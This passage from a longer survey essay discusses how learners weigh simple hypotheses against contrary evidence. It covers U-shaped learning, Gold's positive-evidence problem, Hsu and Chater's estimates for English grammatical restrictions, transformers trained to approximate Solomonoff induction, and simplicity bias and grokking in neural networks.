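Children learning English often use irregular past tenses such as "went" correctly at first, then say things like "breaked" for a while, and finally get both regular and irregular verbs right. Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped learning. In *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning*, Carlucci and Case ask whether some things can be learned only this way.

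In their model, a language is a set of sentences and a grammar is a program that generates exactly those sentences. The learner is also a program. It eventually receives every sentence of the language, in any order, and outputs a grammar after each one. A U-shape occurs if the learner outputs a correct grammar, then a wrong one, then a correct one again.

If a program can learn something by settling on one grammar, some program can learn it that way without U-shapes. But a speaker can behave correctly while alternating between different grammars for the same language, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two grammars are equivalent. A learner that may alternate for ever among a few correct grammars can learn more classes of languages, and it needs U-shapes for some of the additional ones.

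The proof starts with a learner that ends up alternating among at most b correct grammars and never leaves a correct grammar for a wrong one. A second learner copies each grammar when it first appears and ignores repetitions. Once the first learner reaches a correct grammar, all its later ones are correct, and only finitely many are new, so the second learner settles on a single correct grammar. So without U-shapes, alternating doesn't let a learner learn anything more, and any class that requires alternating also requires U-shapes.

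Carlucci and Case describe such a class. They number all programs and treat languages as sets of numbers. In each language of the class, at least one of the two smallest members is the number of a program that generates the language, and no larger member is. The learner can identify the two candidates, but it can run each program for only a limited time before answering. A correct program may be slow to produce the members seen so far while a wrong one produces them quickly. A learner that chooses the program with the better fit so far will then switch to the wrong program and later return. Any learner that learns this class and ends up with at most two grammars for each language must show a U-shape on at least one language.

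Whether a learner needs U-shapes also depends on its memory. Case and Moelius (2008), in *U-shaped, iterative, and iterative-with-counter learning*, prove that U-shapes are unnecessary for a learner that remembers only its latest answer and sees only the current item. But Carlucci and Case report that a learner with only three memory states and no access to its past answers can learn some classes by using U-shapes, and that without U-shapes no number of memory states would let such a learner learn them.

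A stricter rule would forbid returning to any abandoned answer, right or wrong. This reduces what programs can learn even when they have to settle on one grammar, but the size of the loss depends on the subject matter. For families of algebraic structures, *Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures* (2024) proves that learners under this rule can learn exactly as much as learners that merely never abandon a correct answer.

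These theorems limit how far a learner can follow Genin and Kelly's advice. In Kelly's theorem, a learner can be any function of the data, computable or not. A computable learner may need to abandon a true hypothesis because a false one temporarily fits better.

### Broad rules that no sentence can refute

Gold's learners hear only correct sentences, which makes a permissive hypothesis hard to reject. English speakers can shorten "he is" to "he's" in "he's taller than she is", but they do not say "he is taller than she's". A child who believes that "is" can always contract will hear nothing that contradicts this belief, because the broader rule allows every sentence that the stricter rule does.

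Gold showed that learning can be impossible under these conditions. Suppose the language might be any finite set of sentences, or one infinite set that includes them all. An opponent repeats one sentence until the learner names the set containing only that sentence, then adds a second sentence and waits again, and so on. Either the learner fails at some point to name the right finite set, or it keeps changing its answer forever as the opponent works through the infinite set. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) cites a textbook on language acquisition, which repeatedly argues that children cannot learn such restrictions from experience and so must be born with them.

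In Gold's model, an opponent can withhold any sentence for as long as it takes to mislead the learner. Ordinary speakers do not choose their sentences this way. If English allowed "taller than she's", they would sometimes say it, and a learner that predicts how often can count its absence as evidence that it is ungrammatical.

Suppose the broad grammar predicts a contraction in 30 per cent of the places where the strict grammar forbids one. Each time a speaker uses the full form there, the strict grammar gains log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits, over the broad one. If the restriction takes 50 bits to state, the strict grammar is ahead after 98 such occasions. If the broad grammar predicts a contraction in only 1 per cent of those places, the strict grammar needs about 3,450 occasions to get ahead. The evidence comes from occasions when a speaker could have used the missing form, so a learner can infer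 very little from the absence of a form that people rarely have reason to use.

Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi proved in 2007 that a learner with a Solomonoff prior makes only a limited amount of this kind of error. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, explain the result. Let $\Delta_j$ be the probability that the learner gives, before hearing word j, to words that no grammatical sentence could have at that point. Averaged over what speakers might say, the total satisfies

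$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \langle \Delta_j \rangle \le \frac{K(\mu)}{\ln 2}$$

where μ is the process that generates the speech. The probability the learner wastes on ungrammatical words must therefore shrink towards zero, even though nobody ever corrects it.

This follows from the earlier limit on log loss. If the learner gives a probability of Δ to words that cannot occur, it has only 1 − Δ left for those that can. This raises its average loss by at least −log₂(1 − Δ) bits, which is never less than 1.44Δ. Its total loss exceeds that of the true source by at most K(μ) bits, so the probabilities it gives to impossible words add up to at most K(μ)/1.44, about half the limit Hsu and colleagues give.

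The learner can also make the opposite error and badly underestimate the probability of a possible sentence, though it never gives one zero probability. The expected number of words whose probability it underestimates by a factor of f or more is at most K(μ)/log₂(f/e), for any f greater than e (about 2.72). For a factor of ten, the bound is about 0.53 × K(μ).

The theorem holds even if speakers do not choose sentences independently or the language changes partway through. But no program can compute the learner's predictions exactly. The argument also assumes that speakers never produce ungrammatical words. Real speakers sometimes do, so a learner that predicts speech well has to expect some errors.

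*The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2010) outlines a result for a learner that is a program. If sentences are independent draws from a computable distribution and a mild technical condition holds, the learner almost surely settles on exactly that distribution. Before it settles, its guesses may move backwards as well as forwards through its list of candidates.

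### How much English a learner would need

A guarantee that assumes unlimited data does not show whether a child hears enough to learn a restriction. Anne Hsu and Chater used the minimum description length principle to estimate this for 17 restrictions in English that linguists have often debated. For each, they compared a broad grammar with one that adds the restriction.

People say "I'm gonna faint" but not "I'm gonna the store". A broad grammar that lets "going to" contract anywhere uses bits to encode whether each occurrence contracts. A stricter grammar needs extra definitions to separate "going to" before a verb from "going to" before a place, but then uses no bits on contraction before a place. Dividing the length of those definitions in bits by the average number of bits saved per occurrence of "going to" gives the number of occurrences a learner needs to favor the stricter grammar.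 Dividing that by the number of occurrences a year gives the time in years.

Hsu and Chater took their frequencies from a 385-million-word corpus of American English. Some restrictions needed only months or a few years of exposure, and others more than a lifetime. The table shows five of the 17 restrictions, ranked from the least exposure to the most.

| Rank | What the learner must rule out | What people do say |
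|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is as tall as he's. | She's as tall as he is. |
| 4 | He donated the charity some money. | He donated some money to the charity. |
| 11 | I whispered her the secret. | I whispered the secret to her. |
| 14 | I'm gonna the store. | I'm gonna faint. |
| 17 | Which team do you wanna win? | Which team do you wanna beat? |

The estimate for the last of these, the restriction on "wanna", was 3,800 years.

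The absolute figures depend heavily on the assumed number of symbols in the child's grammar. With 100,000 symbols, the number used for these estimates, naming one takes 16.6 bits. With 200, it takes 7.6 bits, and all the times fall by about half. Hsu and colleagues therefore trust the ranking more than the number of years. Another limitation is that nine tenths of the corpus is writing, where "wanna" is presumably much rarer than in speech.

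Even so, a few changes of this size would not reduce 3,800 years to the length of a childhood. Speakers who have the restriction may be born with something that favours it, or they may learn it as part of a more general rule that other sentences also support. The method counts the full complexity of each restriction against that restriction alone, so it would miss any reduction that comes from sharing a general rule.

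To test the ranking, Hsu and colleagues asked 97 native speakers to rate a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence for each construction. They expected a larger gap between the two ratings where the restriction was easier to learn. They report a correlation of 0.35 with a p-value of 0.0045, but with 17 constructions that correlation would have a p-value of about 0.17, which is weak evidence. How often a construction occurred was almost uncorrelated with the ratings (−0.08).

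### Two meanings of "simple"

In the basic raven case, Kelly and the Bayesians both prefer "all ravens are black" to a prediction that a white raven will appear later, and both give up the law when a white raven appears. Neither approach is guaranteed to succeed unless the truth is among the possibilities the learner considers.

Kelly, however, bases his measure of simplicity only on which data would rule out which answers, not on description length. Translating everything into a language with words like "grue" therefore leaves his measure unchanged, whereas Kolmogorov complexity changes with the universal computer. *Ockham, Complexity, and Truth*, which sets out his approach, criticises algorithmic information theorists for not explaining why their bias helps anyone find the truth better than other biases would. Kelly's measure does depend on the question and on the possibilities the learner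 admits. With a different set of possibilities, a learner that minimises retractions may have to predict that green emeralds will turn blue.

The two measures can rank theories in opposite orders. Physicists use conservation laws to explain why certain reactions between particles never occur. Each additional independent law makes a theory longer to state but simpler in Kelly's sense, because it rules out more reactions. The learner that minimises retractions therefore adopts laws that exclude as many unobserved reactions as the data permit. With n known particles, it retracts at most n times, and given current evidence its laws make the same predictions as the ones physicists use.

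In grammar, too, "Contract 'is' anywhere" is shorter than a rule that restricts where "is" can contract, but the restricted rule is simpler in Kelly's sense because a single sentence could refute it. A learner that minimises retractions therefore starts with the restricted rule and drops it after one counterexample. If the learner instead minimises description length, it starts with the broad rule and narrows it only after the contraction has failed to appear on enough occasions when the broad rule would allow it. Hsu and colleagues think the second strategy can explain why children first overgeneralise and later retreat.

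## Learners built or trained to weigh hypotheses by simplicity

Hsu and Chater had to assume that children weigh grammars by description length. Researchers can build the weighting into an artificial learner, or train a network towards a target whose correct predictions they can calculate. They can then compare how much the learner revises its beliefs with how much it should.

### Scoring rules for coloured grids

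Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, wrote a preference for short rules into a puzzle solver. The puzzles come from Mini-ARC, where each example pairs a small grid of coloured cells, usually 5 × 5, with a changed version of it. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, proposed six or 20 rules in English for each puzzle, and each rule h received the score

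$$S(h) = \text{simplicity}(h) \times \text{accuracy}(h)$$

$$\text{simplicity}(h) = 1 - \frac{L(h) - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

Here L(h) is the length of the rule's text in tokens (words or parts of words), and $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest rules proposed. Accuracy is the share of cells in the example grids that the rule gets right. Each rule's weight is its score divided by the total of all the scores, and a weighted vote across the rules then sets the colour of each cell in the new grid.

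For comparison, Barber and colleagues applied Bayesian model averaging to the same rules. They gave all rules equal priors and multiplied together a probability for every cell, using 1 − ε for a correct cell and ε/(K − 1) for a wrong one, where ε is an assumed error rate and K is the number of colours.

| Puzzle | Rules proposed | Cells correct, simplicity scoring | Cells correct, Bayesian averaging | Typical confidence in a cell, in the same order |
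|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns shift alternately up and down | 6 | 64% | 48% | about 0.65 and 0.9 |
| Objects move to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% | about 0.8 and 0.96 |
| Alternating columns again | 20 | 60% | 64% | about 0.5 and 0.8 |

Barber and colleagues conclude that simplicity scoring spreads probability more evenly over competing rules and gives better-calibrated confidence. Three puzzles are too few to establish calibration, and the difference in the last row is a single cell. The spread is also less consistently even than they suggest. Simplicity scoring gives flatter weights in the two puzzles with alternating columns, but in the third its largest weight is 26.5 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent under Bayesian averaging. The rule that fits the third puzzle's examples worst, a 90-degree rotation of the shape, keeps 18.3 per cent of the weight under simplicity scoring and only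 3.3 per cent under Bayesian averaging.

The experiment does not measure revision, because it never adds a contrary example after the solver has set its weights. But the formula implies how the weights would change. Suppose a short rule has a simplicity of 1 and gets 80 per cent of cells right, while a longer rule has a simplicity of 0.5 and gets every cell right. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so the short rule has 62 per cent of the weight. If the solver sees a thousand more grids and the short rule keeps making mistakes at the same rate, it still has 62 per cent. Getting half of all cells wrong lowers a rule's score by only one bit (a factor of two) compared with getting every cell right, however many cells there are.

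Under Bayes' rule, the errors add up. With ten colours and an error rate of 10 per cent, each wrong cell is 6.3 bits of evidence against a rule, so five wrong cells in one grid amount to about 32 bits. (The published Bayesian weights look much gentler than this. Two rules with accuracies of 90 and 88 per cent received weights of 24.2 and 19.8 per cent, although a single extra wrong cell should have made an 81-fold difference.)

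A solver that uses the simplicity score therefore updates too little on evidence because it averages accuracy, not because it prefers short rules. If it multiplied the cell probabilities and kept the same simplicity scores, it would give the evidence its full weight. The simplicity score also penalizes length much less than Solomonoff's prior does. A rule halfway in length between the shortest and the longest gets half the weight of the shortest, whereas Solomonoff's prior halves the weight for a single extra bit.

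### Networks trained on random programs

Another way to build a simplicity-weighted learner is to put the weighting into its training data. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained neural networks to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. Each instruction was equally likely at every point, so a given program of ℓ instructions had probability $7^{-\ell}$, and each extra instruction lowered the log probability by about 2.8 bits.

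The predictor with the lowest average log loss on such data is the Bayesian mixture over the programs, so training pushes the network towards that mixture's predictions, even though the network is never given the programs or a list of hypotheses. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, computing time and network capacity, the trained network would converge to a normalised Solomonoff prior.

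They compared five kinds of network in three sizes. The networks included transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. They also trained the networks on two other kinds of data.

| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binary sequences whose next digit depends on a varying number of earlier digits | exact Bayesian mixture | the largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close |
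| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string | the correct answers | the largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Output of random programs | a loose upper limit on Solomonoff's loss | larger networks did better, and the networks beat the limit |

The first row is the most informative about revision because its correct prediction is known at every step. The simplicity-weighted prior behind these sequences gives probability 1/2 to sources that don't depend on the past and 1/8 to sources that depend only on the last digit, and each further distinction between pasts normally divides the prior by four. A network that matches the exact mixture has learned to start with this preference and to abandon it at about the right rate, at least on typical sequences.

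Nobody can compute the exact Solomonoff prediction for sequences produced by random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues set an upper limit on its error, using the length of a shortened version of the program that produced each sequence. The networks' error was below this limit even though they never saw the program, but the limit is too loose to show how close they came to the ideal.

The networks also had little chance to learn about complicated programs. Any particular ten-instruction program comes up about once in 282 million draws, and training used only 64 million sequences. Many programs produce the same output, which makes that output more likely to appear, but only about one program in 5,000 produced a sequence without a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues later found a sampling method that raised the share of interesting sequences from 0.02 to 2.5 per cent.

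Performance also depended on sequence length. The networks had trained on sequences of 256 symbols, and when they received 1,024, the transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after the 256th. Their errors were often ten times as large as those of the other networks, while the LSTMs' predictions deteriorated least. If a pattern broke at symbol 600, a transformer's failure to adjust would therefore be weak evidence about its prior.

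*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) extends this approach to real-world data and finds that networks pre-trained on random computation then learn faster and generalise better. This is evidence that the pre-training teaches networks something reusable, but not evidence that they learn a simplicity prior.

A theorem published by Li and Teng in 2026 identifies a weakness in any approximation of this kind. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, summarises it. Let η be the number of bits by which the network's average log loss on a whole sequence exceeds that of the ideal mixture. If the true source is μ, the network's total squared error is at most of the order of

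$$K(\mu) + \eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$$

The exact Solomonoff learner has only the first term. For a source with 30 bits of complexity and a network 0.001 bits worse than the ideal, the first term is 30 and the second is about a million. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order occur for infinitely many sources.

Rare sequences hardly affect a network's average loss. If one training sequence in a million begins in a certain way, and the network loses an extra 100 bits on each of those, its average loss rises by only 0.0001 bits. A network that imitates a simplicity-weighted mixture almost perfectly on average can therefore still predict badly after an opening that is improbable under the mixture. A long regular run that suddenly breaks can be such an opening, so the network might fail to revise its predictions in the cases where revision matters most.

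Suwandi shows that the problem can get worse when an agent acts on the predictions, because its actions then determine which situations the predictor faces. If the agent often takes an action that was 100 times rarer in the training data, the second term can grow up to 100-fold.

### A complexity penalty that comes from the likelihood

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on data from two classes of hypotheses, a simple one and a complex one that contains it. The data came from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of the preceding symbols, one in an order-1 chain and three in an order-3 chain. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two earlier symbols make no difference. A learner could therefore use order-3 statistics for everything without the data ever contradicting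 it.

After training on an equal mixture of order-1 and order-3 Markov chains, with a new random chain for every sequence, the transformers predicted from the last symbol alone when the sequence came from an order-1 chain, and from the last three when it came from an order-3 chain.

The training mixture gave both orders the same prior, so the preference for the simpler one must come from elsewhere. It comes from the likelihood of each class, which is an average over all the chains in the class. For a sequence X of length T with V possible symbols, the likelihood of order s is roughly

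$$\log_2 P(X|s) \approx \log_2 \hat{P}_s(X) - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log_2 T$$

where $\hat{P}_s(X)$ is the probability of the sequence under the best-fitting chain of order s. An order-s chain has $V^s(V-1)$ adjustable probabilities, and each costs half of $\log_2 T$ bits.

A whole class of hypotheses can be penalised for being permissive, just as a single hypothesis can. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) traces how statisticians came to recognise this penalty. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys favoured simple laws by assigning them higher priors. From the late 1970s, others noticed that averaging over a law's unknown parameters produces a similar preference, even without those higher priors.

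Fowlie's example is a falling ball whose height follows either a quadratic law or a cubic law with one more parameter. Four measurements that fit both laws favour the quadratic by factors of about 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2, which multiply to about 120, or 6.9 bits. The third measurement has the largest effect because the first two nearly determine the quadratic law, which then predicts the third height precisely, while the cubic law still allows a wide range of heights.

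The penalty follows automatically only after someone chooses a prior over the parameters. Fowlie's calculation uses a prior that allows the cubic term to be large. If the learner instead expects the term to be tiny, the two laws make nearly the same predictions and the penalty vanishes.

So a learner that starts with no preference between two classes can still come to favour the simple one strongly, and its advantage grows with more data. The simple model of Wilde's novel gained its 40,000-bit lead in much the same way.

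### When the simple class gives way

The same formula determines when the learner should switch. If the sequence really comes from an order-3 chain, the order-3 class fits better by a roughly constant number of bits per symbol, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. With two symbols, for example, the order-3 class might fit better by 0.1 bits per symbol.

| Symbols seen | Gain in fit for order 3, in bits | Extra penalty for order 3, in bits | Class ahead |
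|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 19.9 | order 1, by 9.9 |
| 250 | 25 | 23.9 | order 3, by 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 29.9 | order 3, by 70 |

A learner that still uses order-1 statistics after 100 symbols is following Bayes' rule, even though the true source is more complex. Deora and colleagues tested a transformer at varying context lengths and found that, from about 200 symbols onwards, its predictions on order-3 sequences were closest to order-3 statistics. On order-1 sequences, its predictions stayed close to order-1 statistics at every length.

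The transformer also received sequences of orders it had never seen in training. On order-4 sequences it used order-3 statistics, the nearest it had. On order-2 sequences it moved away from order 1 but did not settle clearly on anything else. It abandoned the simple explanation in both cases, but it had not learned the correct replacement.

A transformer trained only on order-3 chains, the complex class, did not show the preference for simplicity and used order-3 statistics even for order-1 sequences. As the share of order-1 sequences in training rose, transformers took longer to learn order-3 statistics and tended to predict as if every sequence were order 1. The smallest network in one comparison learned only order-1 statistics, so its persistence with the simple explanation is not evidence of a strong prior.

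Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, ran a similar test in which one observation can refute the simple class. The learner sees pairs of numbers from 0 to 15. In half of the sequences, the pairs follow a "rotation", a rule that adds a fixed amount to the first number to get the second, wrapping round at 16. In the other half, they follow an arbitrary one-to-one matching. Five pairs that fit a rotation give 15 bits of evidence for the rotation class, which raises its probability from 50 to 99.997 per cent. If the sixth pair does not fit, that probability falls to zero, as with the white raven.

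On average, a small transformer's uncertainty on this task was within 0.12 bits of the correct value. But this average is a poor measure of how the network handles late refutations, because they are rare. An arbitrary matching is consistent with a rotation for five pairs only once in 32,760 sequences, so this happened about 150 times in the 9.6 million training sequences.

When Dalal and colleagues replaced the numbers with symbols whose meaning changed from one sequence to the next, the transformer failed to recognise rotations at all, as did a network 112 times larger. Even with the changing symbols, small transformers came within 0.01 bits of the ideal on rules that need no arithmetic, such as functions that undo themselves when applied twice. A network may thus fail to use strong evidence because it cannot compute the pattern that makes the data evidence.

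Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, whose training mixture they did not control. Each prompt gave example strings of five to seven binary digits, each with a label. In some prompts, every label matched both the first digit and the majority value of three particular digits. On a final string where the two differed, GPT-4 mostly answered with the first digit. Other prompts were designed so that only the majority value matched every label, and GPT-4's answers then agreed more with the majority value.

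If these two rules are the only candidates, the likelihood cannot explain the first result, because both rules predict every label with certainty. In that case, the preference must come from the starting odds that GPT-4 acquired in training.

The second result doesn't show that GPT-4 discovered the majority rule. Deora and colleagues chose examples on which the two rules disagree, and there are only two possible labels, so the correct label was always the opposite of the first digit. GPT-4 could have answered correctly by inverting that digit. The result does suggest that GPT-4 dropped "copy the first digit" when every example contradicted it, but no prompt gave examples that fit that rule followed by examples that contradicted it.

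### Do transformers approximate Solomonoff induction?

Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, propose that transformers approximate Solomonoff's method more closely than any other existing predictor. They argue for this without new experiments. In principle, a transformer can imitate any program, and there is evidence that large random networks contain small subnetworks that can learn a task well on their own. They suggest that training finds the useful subnetworks and gives them more influence, much as Bayes' rule shifts weight to the programs that fit the data.

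Young and Witbrock also list evidence against the idea. Transformers generalise worse on tasks that require more elaborate memory, and real networks have limited precision. The transformers that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained failed on long sequences, although Young and Witbrock think their position encoding may be the cause. As a fallback, they suggest that a transformer may resemble a mixture over simpler machines with a fixed amount of memory. Such a mixture could still give more weight to simple hypotheses, but the guarantee that it eventually finds any computable truth would no longer hold.

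*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents a theorem that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior. The proof treats the trained model's parameters as part of the universal computer, so any text the model predicts well has a short program on that computer. This seems to make the result true largely by construction, since one could build any other predictor into a computer in the same way. Suwandi adds that such interpretations do not establish that any deployed model is close to the ideal mixture.

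*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against a transferred simplicity prior. It re-examines a 2023 claim by Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths that a network had absorbed a prior for simplicity through meta-training. Meta-training adjusts a network's initial weights over many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. McCoy and Griffiths used artificial languages, mostly simple ones, as the tasks.

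Goodale and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial languages with description lengths spread evenly from 0 to 100. They meta-trained some networks mostly on the simple languages and others mostly on the complex ones. Both groups learned new languages about equally well, and much better than networks without meta-training. If meta-training transferred the prior, the networks trained mostly on complex languages should have generalised badly. After seeing "a", "aa" and "aaa", for example, they should have been more likely to memorise those three strings than to infer that any number of a's is allowed.

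Meta-training on one language could help as much as meta-training on all 5,000. One language that helped this much consists of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order. Languages that require no counting helped little. Goodale and colleagues infer that the networks learned a counting mechanism they could reuse later. To check this, they repeated the experiment with GRUs, a related type of network that earlier work had found unable to count. The GRUs gained nothing from meta-training.

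They did not look inside the networks for a counter, and all their networks were LSTMs or GRUs, so the result does not refute Young and Witbrock's claim about transformers. The result also concerns a different kind of learning, because their networks kept updating their weights on each new language, and that training could have overridden any initial prior. Grau-Moya's and Deora's networks were tested with fixed weights on the kind of data they had trained on, where imitating the Bayesian mixture minimized their loss. A network can learn to do that without carrying a general preference for simplicity into new tasks, and the transformers trained only on order-3 chains showed no such preference even on order-1 sequences.

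## What ordinary networks do with exceptions to a simple rule

If the networks described so far learned a preference for simple hypotheses, they learned it from data that researchers had designed to teach it. Ordinary neural networks show such a preference before any training. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2018 that networks with randomly set weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes) computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. Training then adjusts the weights to fit examples, some of which may contradict the simplest rule.

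### The bias towards simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this bias on a small problem. Their functions take seven binary inputs and answer yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To estimate a function's complexity K, they measured how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. The probability of a function f stayed below a limit that falls exponentially with its complexity:

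$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where a and b are constants.

Earlier work could not show that this bias makes networks predict well, because nobody could vary it much. Mingard and colleagues used a type of network in which larger random starting weights weaken the bias. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. The strongly biased network predicted much better than the weakly biased one when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

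Even the weakly biased network strongly favored simple functions by ordinary standards. It gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, an advantage of 83 bits. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex functions will together outweigh the simple ones unless the prior at least halves with each extra bit. If the prior fell by a factor of $2^{0.9}$ per bit instead of 2, functions with 100 extra bits of complexity would together have about 1,000 times as much weight as the simpler ones.

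Training acted on this prior much as Bayes' rule would. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior by the likelihood to predict how complex the learned functions would be, and the predictions captured the main trends in the trained networks. Because training continued until the network made no errors, a function's likelihood was 1 if it fitted every example and 0 otherwise. A single contrary example therefore eliminated even a very simple function, as the white raven eliminated the law, and the bias toward simplicity affected only which function replaced it.

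Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that small weights and short programs are closely related. Write θ for the weights of a network that computes the function f, and δ for the smallest non-zero size a weight can have. As functions become more complex,

$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

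The left side is the sum of the weights' sizes, each measured in units of the smallest one and raised to the power p. In the most economical networks, this is roughly the number of non-zero weights. A description of the network must give the position of each of those weights, and each position takes about as many bits as the logarithm of their number. In the other direction, Musat shows how to store a program in the pattern of which weights are zero. A function with a complexity of a million bits needs about 50,000 of the smallest weights, or one for every 20 bits.

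The theorem assumes a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, has unlimited memory and stores its weights with fixed precision. It implies that the best possible result of training, with a well-chosen amount of weight decay, compresses the data about as well as the single most probable hypothesis under a simplicity-weighted prior. Real training may not find that result. Musat also doubts that the whole range of plausible weights, under the usual priors on them, matches a Bayesian mixture over programs.

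Some experimental evidence suggests that weights become simpler during training. In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two-valued weights to recognise handwritten digits, 200 times for each of five network sizes. An estimate of the weights' algorithmic complexity followed the training error more closely than a purely statistical measure did. However, smoothed curves that both drift during training correlate easily. Sakabe and colleagues also left out the late stage when networks start to memorise individual examples, where exceptions would matter most.

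### Fitting noise and still predicting well

Large networks often fit mislabelled examples exactly, whereas a learner that prefers simple functions might be expected to ignore a few of them. The networks still predict new cases well, which researchers call benign interpolation. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why this was a surprise. Classical learning theory limits the gap between a learner's error on its training data and its error on new data, provided that the set of functions it can choose from is not too flexible. The limit is useless for networks that can fit almost anything. The classical advice for flexible learners is to accept a worse fit in exchange for simplicity, but these networks fit their training data exactly.

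According to recent explanations, training finds a simple function among all those that fit the data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole set of functions, and that no theorem connects the simplicity of one chosen function with good prediction. In their view, these explanations appeal to simplicity where earlier ones relied on a theorem.

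The results on seven-input functions partly answer this objection by showing what else must be true. The strongly biased network did better only when the target was simple. Mingard and colleagues found the same with images of handwritten digits. They trained networks to fit 1,000 images perfectly, first with correct labels and then with a quarter or half of the labels corrupted. The advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank as the corruption made the target more complex. So the explanation needs an assumption about the world as well as one about networks, and Sterkenburg and colleagues want the assumption about the world defended.

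A rule with listed exceptions can fit noise and still predict well, because it repeats the wrong label for each mislabelled example it has seen and follows the rule everywhere else. Testing whether networks learn something like this requires a task in which the rule and the exceptions have distinguishable effects on the weights.

### Addition with a third of the answers wrong

Modular addition is such a task. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and wrap round like hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 gives 3. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that networks trained on small problems of this kind could first memorise their examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on 4,704 examples, half of the 9,409 possible pairs, after replacing 35 per cent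 of the answers (about 1,650) with random ones.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on the training answers | Accuracy on new pairs | Corrupted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% | memorised |
| 5 | 70–90% | near 100% | partly memorised |
| 15 | about 65% | near 100% | replaced by the correct sums |
| 20 | falls to guessing | falls to guessing | replaced at first, then everything is lost |

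Without weight decay, the network learned the rule but also reproduced the wrong training answer for every corrupted example. With a weight decay of 15, it gave the correct sum even for those examples. With a weight decay of 20, it learned to do the same, but its weights then kept shrinking until it could no longer add.

Doshi and colleagues could look for the rule inside the network because they knew an exact solution to the task, in which each neuron's weights rise and fall in a regular wave across the numbers 0 to 96. In the network trained without weight decay, one group of neurons had wave-like weights and another did not. When the researchers removed the least wave-like neurons first, the network gradually lost the corrupted answers but still added new pairs correctly. When they removed the most wave-like neurons first, it lost the ability to add new pairs but kept the corrupted answers.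 On a corrupted example, the intact network's output had a higher peak at the memorised answer and a lower one at the correct sum. This is very close to a rule with a separately stored list of exceptions.

The rule survives even though a third of the data contradicts it, because using it still saves about 16,000 bits. Memorising all 4,704 answers without the rule takes about 31,000 bits, since each answer is one of 97 numbers. With the rule, a learner has to specify only which examples are exceptions and their answers, which takes about 15,000 bits, or nine per exception.

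A learner could memorise the exceptions, or it could treat them as noise, holding that the rule is right and that answers are randomly corrupted 35 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, encoding the data takes about 15,000 bits either way, because random errors have no pattern that would shorten a list of them. The evidence therefore favours neither option, and a detail of training such as weight decay can determine whether the network memorises the exceptions.

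Weight decay has this effect because training with it minimises, at least approximately, the error on the data plus a multiple of the size of the weights. Tripling that multiple has the same effect on the minimum as counting each example one third as much. Stronger weight decay therefore works like the reduced learning rate η that Grünwald and van Ommen used to protect a good simple hypothesis when all the candidates were false. Musat notes that the modern form of weight decay, which Doshi and colleagues used, does not fit the Bayesian interpretation exactly. A network with strong weight decay resists exceptions because the data count for less relative to the penalty on large weights, even if its starting bias is the same.

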